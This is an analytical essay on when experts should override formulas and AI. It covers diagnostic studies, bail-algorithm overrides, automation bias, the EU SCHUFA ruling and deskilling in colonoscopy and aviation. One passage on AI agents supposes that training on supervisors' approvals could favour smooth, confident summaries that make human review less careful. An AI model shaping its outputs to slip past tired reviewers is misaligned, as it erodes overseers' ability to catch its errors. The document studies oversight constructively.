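Meehl wanted to count how often experts are right when they make exceptions to a formula. People often cite his example of a professor whose broken leg will keep him from his usual Friday movie as a reason to let experts override formulas, but not every exception is that clear. Suppose a formula predicts that each of 1,000 professors will go to the movies, and 900 do. An expert overrides the prediction for 60 of the 1,000. Twenty have broken legs and stay home. The other 40 only look tired, and 36 of them go anyway. Her overrides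 correct 24 predictions and spoil 36, so she gets 888 right, compared with 900 for the formula alone. If she had overridden it only for the broken legs, she would have gotten 920 right.

An expert may feel sure in both kinds of case, so Meehl would ignore her if her record on such exceptions was worse than the formula's. This is sensible, but it requires enough similar cases to compare the two records. If a kind of case comes up only once in ten years, neither the expert nor the formula will build up a useful record on it.

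In a 1989 study of intensive care, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients, taken their histories and read their test results predicted more accurately than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the doctor may have noticed something at the bedside that the score left out. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. An expert's advantage can therefore be real but temporary if it consists of facts that someone can add to the formula.

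### Where doctors hold their own

Diagnosis of physical illness is the main exception to the pattern. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between doctors and statistical rules for 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. It compared how many sick patients the doctors and the rules each wrongly cleared, and how many patients each cleared in total, since clearing a patient may spare them further tests.

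In 36 of the 46 comparisons, rules and doctors missed similar proportions of diagnoses. The rules produced fewer false alarms in nine of these 36, which makes them the better method there. In eight comparisons the rules missed more diagnoses, and in six of those they did not produce fewer false alarms either. In the other two of the 46, the rules missed fewer diagnoses but produced more false alarms.

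Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly come from where each side sets its threshold. One of the studies covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung, of whom 561 did. If doctors had cleared every patient they gave less than a 15% chance of a clot, they would have cleared 67% and missed about 160 clots. A strict checklist would have cleared only 24% and missed about 25. It would have caught about 135 more clots, but about 3,500 more patients would have needed further tests. Neither method is simply more accurate, and the choice between them depends on how bad it is to miss a clot compared with giving an unnecessary scan, which can't be determined from these data.

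The doctors in these studies may have had two advantages over the parole interviewers and admissions committees. They had usually examined the patient, and in 33 of the 46 comparisons they had also collected information in a structured way, which may have drawn their attention to the facts the rule used. But many of the studies had weaknesses, and Sanders and colleagues think one common weakness probably favoured the rules. The review covers research up to early 2013, so it compares doctors with simple scores, not with recent AI.

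### What an average score leaves out

A formula that predicts better than experts on average may still be the wrong tool if the conditions it relies on don't hold. Populations change, and Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because old ones lose accuracy. By contrast, some medical risk scores stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

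Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about this in hiring. They argue that what makes a good manager has changed little over the decades, and that a simple weighted sum still works well when the ideal weights shift somewhat. If a job did change, they would have experts choose new weights and then apply them by formula. Both sides could be right, since jobs may be more stable than patients and treatments. But a regulator would need to know how stable a field had been before trusting an old result.

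A score also leaves out anything the researchers didn't measure, and Recht notes that doctors and judges often consider unmeasured benefits. A parole board might release a man a month early because his mother is dying. If he is equally likely to reoffend either way, the early release doesn't improve the board's score, although most people would see some good in it.

### How far language models widen the scope

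Much expert work used to fail Meehl's conditions for using a formula, which were that a machine could read the information and that the answer came from a short list. As late as 1986, Meehl noted that machines could barely recognise printed characters. Language models can now read a doctor's notes and propose diagnoses that nobody listed in advance.

The most direct test of this is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April. The researchers ran five experiments on difficult written cases, with hundreds of physicians for comparison, then tested the model on the cases of real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that the model was OpenAI's o1-preview, and that the team assessed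 it on 76 cases at arrival, at first contact with a physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care.

Two experienced physicians and the model each gave a second opinion on these cases, and other physicians rated the answers without knowing which came from the model. When patients first arrived and the least information was available, the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Those percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 patients. At the later stages, the reviewers rated the model as good as or better than the physicians.

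This is a striking result for a question that Meehl would have left to experts. However, chance could account for some of the nine-patient lead over the better physician, and all the patients came from one hospital. The scoring also required a person to judge whether a diagnosis was close enough to count, unlike in the parole studies, where a released prisoner either reoffended or didn't.

The model worked only from text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* notes that clinicians also have to take in images, sounds and the way a patient behaves. A comparison based on written records therefore leaves out much of what may have helped doctors in the older studies of diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. His colleague Raj Manrai said no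 one on the team thought the findings supported replacing doctors.

The model was also old by the time the study appeared in *Science*. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, came out in December 2024, and by April 2026 the researchers had dropped "superhuman" from the title. Newer models may well do better on the same cases. But a higher score wouldn't show whether patients recover more often when a hospital uses the model, and a correct diagnosis helps only if it changes what someone does. The researchers want trials that follow patients forward to find out. David Reich, a senior physician at Mount Sinai in New York who was not involved, agreed and said the open question was how to bring such a model into clinical work to improve care. That depends partly on how doctors respond to its advice, which the contest did not test.

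It is hard to test how well software decides medical necessity for an insurer. Although the decision is a yes-or-no question about a written file, which suits software, no later event shows whether a refused treatment was necessary. A patient may recover without a treatment or get worse despite it. Researchers could ask other physicians to judge the same files, but that would measure how often the software agrees with physicians, and the physicians might be wrong when the two disagree. Testing narrower predictions, such as whether a scan will change a patient's treatment, could give a firmer answer.

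## When the machine recommends and the human signs

Most rules that reserve a decision for a human let a machine advise that person. California lets insurers use software as long as a physician makes the determination, and many courts give judges a computed risk score before they decide on bail. The person can approve or override the machine's recommendation. This combines the machine's accuracy with a human check only if the overrides are good, and the person must keep making them for the decision to stay human in substance.

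### When a veto helps

Suppose a program is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a reviewer overrides it in 100 of them. With only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the program was wrong. If 30 of the overrides are right, the reviewer has corrected 30 errors and spoiled 70 correct answers, which leaves 860 right. If 70 are right, the total rises to 940. In general, if she overrides n decisions and is right in a share r of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

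n × (2r − 1)

This is positive only if r is more than one half. With more than two possible answers, she might replace one wrong answer with another, so it is positive only if she is right more often than the program in the cases she overrides.

If the reviewer overrode 100 cases at random, she would be right in only about ten of them, and the total would fall to 820. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the program is wrong half the time, which is five times its usual error rate. If the program were right 99% of the time, that would be fifty times its usual error rate. A veto therefore gets harder to use well as the program improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

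*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition and applies it to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

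| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |

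The link between the last two columns is mostly arithmetic, but the studies also found that overriding the AI reduced the number of correct answers in all four tasks where the AI was clearly better. For example, radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI 440 times and were right 202 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. Five of the seven studies, including these four, used a simulated AI, so results with real products might differ.

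Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation very well. In the four studies where the AI was better, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, but they were bad at telling when the AI needed correcting.

### What larger comparisons show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on this. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of −0.23, but much better than people alone (0.64).

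The average hides a large difference between experiments. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One set of experiments found both effects with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
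| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Malone says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that the better human is "probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI". This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. If it is right, it is a problem for reservation rules, because people have reason to drop a rule when the machine is better, which is also when a human veto is most likely to do harm.

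However, the hotel reviews show why a legislature might accept the harm. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, out of the 18 that had separated them from the AI. If lawmakers want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy, a human with good advice may give them most of the improvement. They can't rely on explanations for the rest, since neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference on average. Nearly all the experiments let the person make the whole final decision, and only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

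Physicians gained far less in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 doctors and six difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors with their usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance. But the doctors with GPT-4 had a chatbot they could question rather than a finished recommendation, and some may have questioned it badly. Goh and colleagues warn against letting the model diagnose by itself, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in each case.

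Other trials have been more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about treating patients rather than diagnosing them, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

The strongest results come from cancer screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If he is right,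 an insurer's physicians should find it hard to improve on software that recommends a denial, because checking the recommendation means working through the file. The Swedish trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

### Automation bias

In an experiment on automation bias that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures may not carry over to hospitals, because real systems make far fewer errors than this one and nobody's health depended on the answers. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians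 about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so the effect isn't peculiar to machines.

Training doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from accepting a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. Those given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

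A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success. It gave 72 doctors recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in half the cases. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher, so automation bias can be reduced. But three other language models produced the ratings, and a doctor who becomes suspicious only when the rating is red is still relying on AI to judge which recommendations to doubt.

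Better machines may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. It is reasonable to read less carefully when the AI is nearly always right, but reviewers who do so may miss its few errors, which are the reason for having a reviewer.

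### Judges who keep overriding

Studies of bail suggest that judges don't always defer to the machine. If they did, the decisions reserved for them would quickly become formalities. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The city had been using risk scores since the mid-2000s, so the judges had had more than ten years to start deferring.

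Most of these overrides made things worse by the only standard the law allows, which is whether the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. The researchers compared each judge with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but cases reach judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from judges who released nearly everyone. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly seven in ten would have done better by choosing at random.

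The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. A formula that predicted their decisions from the data did worse than the judges did, the reverse of what usually happens when researchers replace experts with an equation. So some people do notice important facts that an algorithm misses. Giving the veto only to these judges would be sensible, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them.

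Humans in this city still made the decision in substance, and it was less accurate as a result. A high override rate is therefore not necessarily good news, because it shows that people are deciding without showing that they should be.

Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may properly consider things other than risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores influenced judges but that judges often showed leniency to young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk. Many people think youth is a reason for mercy, so these departures may have been deliberate rather than mistaken. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, whereas the forecast of gradual erosion implies they would use them more.

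Other evidence shows that a recommendation can change a decision without adding information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and in an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that these differences widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

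### How a recommendation could become the decision

The forecast that people will end up only signing relies on a ratchet with roughly five steps:

1. The machine's recommendation becomes the default.
2. The employer hires only as many reviewers as it needs if they usually accept.
3. Reviewers have to justify overriding the machine but not agreeing with it.
4. When an override turns out badly, the reviewer gets the blame.
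5. Managers treat a high override rate as a sign of poor work.

There is some evidence that recommendations work as defaults even among independent judges. In one mid-Atlantic city, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

Staffing probably matters more, because it determines whether a reviewer could disagree if she wanted to. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed in two months would have taken 100 hours of work. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or more than 140 doctors working full time. A company that has staffed for the first figure can't return to careful review by telling its doctors to be more careful. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he could submit 50 denials in ten seconds. (Cigna disputes ProPublica's account.)

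Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that this is close to inevitable, because a company with enough staff to review every decision properly would not have needed to automate. That is too strong, since the Swedish radiologists did much less reading and still found more cancers. AI can save labour without making the remaining human work worthless. But his argument does apply to a company that bought the software mainly to spend less on reviewers.

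Requiring reasons only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could override for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. The officers who prepared their reports needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override, and recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The two jobs differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the approval rule. An employer could avoid the imbalance by requiring a reason for every decision, including those that follow the machine, though this would use up some of the time the machine saves.

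Fear of blame is the best supported of the five. Albright thinks lenient recommendations affect judges because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice is blamed less if that person commits a crime. Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. Doctors also worry about being sued.

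The clearest example of judging employees' work by how far it deviates from an algorithm's output also comes from insurance. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, had told employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted, and that those who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. If the report is accurate, employees could not disagree with the algorithm about a patient without risking their jobs.

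Employers can discourage overrides in good faith. An insurer that checked 100 overrides and found only 30 of them right would have a good reason to do so. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which the managers who most often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees, and a company that read it might sensibly start counting overrides. But a simple count discourages the best reviewers along with the rest, and it discourages overrides made for reasons that the accuracy measure leaves out, such as mercy. After some years, reviewers may lose the skill to disagree even if their employer invites them to.

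No study has followed an organisation through all five steps, so the sequence is still a conjecture. The evidence suggests that this ratchet is a greater danger for reserved decisions inside companies than for those in courts. Judges have no manager who sets their pace or ranks them by how often they agree with the software, and they have continued to override it. An insurer's doctors are employees, and the company that chooses the software also decides how much time they get for each file.

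### Whether the SCHUFA test can stop it

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, protects people against solely automated decisions. Clyde argued in 2021 that companies could avoid these protections by setting up a department of human reviewers. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company.

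A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only calculated the score and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA could explain it but wouldn't have to if it wasn't considered to have made the decision.

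This test suits the ratchet better than a rule that only checks for a human signature, because it depends on how much influence the recommendation has. A company can't avoid the test by calling the machine's output advice. By similar reasoning, a European insurer whose doctors approved denials in batches would have trouble claiming that the doctors had decided.

The test is harder to apply to a very accurate machine. If a program is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 990 times, and so would a reviewer who overrode ten cases without reading anything. Someone who counted agreements would conclude that both draw strongly on the recommendation, although only one is making decisions. Companies might also respond to the test by setting a minimum number of overrides. In the earlier example, a reviewer who met a 10% quota by overriding cases at random would reduce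 correct decisions from 900 to 820.

Even if a decision fails the test, EU law allows it to be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, but the employee who reviews the case may draw just as strongly on the same score. The European Commission has proposed amending the provision.

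The ruling could still slow the ratchet if courts and regulators looked at the conditions in which people review the software's recommendations, such as how long an insurer's physicians spend on each file and what happens to those who often disagree with it.

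## How human deciders lose the skill to decide

A reviewer can correct a machine only if she can still judge cases without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to take this ability away from the people who are supposed to step in when it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants that largely ran themselves while an operator watched.

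Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to notice when something has gone wrong and take over. If this rarely happens, the operator gets little practice, and someone who used to run a plant well may become a beginner again. But emergencies demand more skill than normal operation. More reliable automation means even less practice, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

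Watching the machine doesn't keep the operator ready. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people lose attention when watching a display on which little happens. She also argues that if a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, it can't sensibly rely on human judgment to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. She calls checking the computer "an impossible task", but that goes too far for decisions where the computer's answer is easy to check.

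Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. People who supervise agents approve one request after another until they stop reading carefully, and over time they lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. The paper adds that developers often use people's approval to train AI. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make supervisors even less careful. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, and some of its evidence for lost skill comes from early studies and users' own reports.

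### Three ways to lose a skill

Suppose an insurer's physicians spend ten years mostly approving the software's recommendations. The skill of judging a file could disappear in three ways:

- Fading: physicians who once judged files well get worse through lack of practice.
- Missed learning: physicians hired during those ten years never learn to judge a file unaided.
- Shrinking: the insurer needs fewer physicians for this work, so fewer people train for it.

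Faded skill is probably the easiest loss to reverse, because the physicians once knew how to do the job. Someone who never learned needs a teacher, and a shrunken profession may have few teachers left. Bainbridge worried about missed learning in 1983, when former manual operators supervised automated plants with skills their successors would lack. She also described the supervisor's job as "very boring but very responsible", which may help explain why fewer people would want it.

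Most of the direct evidence is about people losing skills they already had. Researchers usually test people who are still in the job, so they miss those who decided not to enter it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

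*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. Once AI was introduced, the date determined whether an examination used it. The comparison leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the AI. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

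In 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

However, patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI, and the centres were busier in the second period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

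It is also unclear how much harm the drop would cause. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at 0.06 per examination. Sánchez describes the study as a "signal" that needs further testing rather than a demonstrated effect.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp may or may not be an adenoma).

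| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained after they stopped using it. The experienced doctors did about equally well in all three phases. So the trial found no lasting learning or deskilling.

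This need not contradict the Polish result, because the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days throughout the second period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If they didn't rely on it, they had little reason to lose skill by using it.

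A modest loss of skill would also be consistent with both the Norwegian and the Polish results. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the fall in the odds of finding a polyp could be as large as 24%, while in the Polish study the fall in the odds of finding an adenoma could be as little as 11%. The Norwegian trial had weaknesses, since it always used the same order of phases and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last one.

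Neither study provides much evidence about missed learning. Even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so none of them had learned the job with AI from the start.

The Polish conditions are more typical of those under which a rule reserving a decision for humans would operate, because an organisation that adopts AI usually keeps it. The Norwegian result is more relevant to whether people could take a decision back from AI. It gives some reason for optimism, but only for people who have been exposed to AI for months rather than decades.

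### Airline pilots

Pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

The 16 pilots could still control the plane by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance turned off. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. None had been practising this kind of navigation.

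A 1971 experiment had found the same pattern in people who stopped flying for four months. Well-learned hand-eye skills lasted, while cognitive skills faded. This is a problem for reserved decisions, because judging a claim or a parole application is almost entirely cognitive.

Pilots who often let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks, so staying mentally involved may protect a skill even when the machine does the work. But the study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses.

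Lost skill was also an issue in the inquiry into Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which hit a seawall while landing in San Francisco in July 2013. The crash killed three people and injured more than 150, according to ABC News' *Asiana Crash Hearing Highlights Pilots' Dependency on Automation* (2013). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the crew had mismanaged the descent and had not monitored their speed properly. The pilot at the controls had also accidentally turned off the automatic speed control.

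Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until they had descended to 1,000 feet. The NTSB's inquiry slides, *Operational Factors*, describe the pilot at the controls as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". An instructor sat beside him but did not intervene in time. AINonline (2014) reports that the NTSB recommended giving Asiana's pilots more opportunities to fly manually.

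The NTSB also blamed the complexity of the automatic systems and how Boeing's documentation described them. A pilot with the same skills might have landed safely with simpler controls. Christopher Hart, the agency's acting chairman, said automation had made flying safer overall, so the accident is a reason to keep pilots in practice rather than remove the autopilot.

### How neglect weakens the case for the rule

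Deskilling can make a machine look better even when the machine hasn't changed. The insurer's physicians get 8,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, while its software would get 5,000 wrong. Suppose that after ten years of signing the software's recommendations, the physicians would get 11,000 wrong on their own. The gap would have doubled from 3,000 errors to 6,000, and a legislator who measured it then would find the case for repealing the rule twice as strong.

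The Polish figures show how much the comparison can depend on timing:

| Unaided examinations used for comparison | Unaided | With AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After AI was introduced | 22.4% | 25.3% | +2.9 points |
| Before AI was introduced | 28.4% | 25.3% | −3.1 points |

A trial conducted entirely after AI was introduced would have made it look helpful, but a comparison with the earlier period makes it look harmful. The apparent harm is not statistically significant after adjustment, and the comparison has the same flaws as the rest of the study. Still, Budzyń and colleagues think trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill.

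Patients who need a decision now will get today's physicians, so a defender of the rule can fairly compare the software with physicians as they were before it only if retraining could restore their skill. If six months of practice would bring the physicians back to 8,000 errors, then 3,000 of the 6,000 extra errors result from the insurer's failure to train them. If their skill can't be restored, the full 6,000 is the right figure to use, even though neglect caused part of it.

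Deskilling also makes the human veto less useful, because a less skilled reviewer is worse at spotting the machine's mistakes.

### If the machine is always available

People rarely worry that calculators have made them worse at long division. In a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison with calculators and autopilot, and call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps could give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

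The objection is strong if the only worry is that the machine might stop working. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is unavailable for 100 of them. If lost skill lowers unaided detection by 6 percentage points, doctors will miss adenomas in six more of those 100 patients. To keep their skills up, the hospital could have them do one examination in ten without AI. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. With that difference, doctors would miss adenomas in 80 more patients during the 1,000 practice examinations, in order to prevent six misses when the AI is unavailable.

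The calculation changes if unaided skill also helps doctors when they use AI, for instance by letting them notice growths it misses. If practice without AI raised detection by even one percentage point in the other 9,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 90 more patients, which would more than make up for those missed during practice. No study has measured whether practice has this effect. The missed growths may also matter less than their number suggests, because many of the extra growths that AI finds are small and unlikely to become cancer.

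How much a failure matters also depends on whether the decision can wait. An insurer whose software breaks down can usually postpone a denial until the next day. But nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in the air, to use Bainbridge's example.

The comparison with calculators works less well for reserved decisions, because no law requires a person to do long division. If a legislature wants people to make parole decisions because it believes citizens should judge one another, a board that can no longer judge without the machine defeats that purpose, even if the machine never fails. If the legislature cared only about accuracy, it could drop the rule and keep a few skilled people to test the machine.

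### What might keep the skill alive

The most obvious remedy is regular unaided practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off. The Polish study casts some doubt on this remedy, because its doctors were already working without AI in nearly half of their examinations after AI was introduced. If their performance dropped because they lost skill, frequent unaided work did not prevent the loss. Practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, which ordinary examinations seldom provide.

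Another option is blind reading, in which the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because it prevents people from anchoring on the machine's answer. It also gives the employer a continuous record of unaided judgments. But it saves almost no human time if it applies to every case. Bainbridge cites a study in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made the decision themselves and then also had to check the computer.

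An insurer could limit the cost by using blind reading for only one file in ten. With 100,000 files a year and ten minutes per blind reading, this would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one physician's working year. A large insurer could afford that, but nobody has shown that one file in ten is enough to maintain the skill.

Simulators let people practise without risk to patients or passengers. They are most useful for rare and dangerous events, such as an engine failure or, for Patriot missile crews, an incoming attack. After the crash in San Francisco, Asiana increased simulator training for landings without automation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). But Bainbridge argues that training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

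For decisions made on paper, a set of old files can serve as a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the machine's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and prescribing a break or retraining when the reviewer doesn't. This is easy when the right answer is known, but for medical necessity it often isn't. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff.

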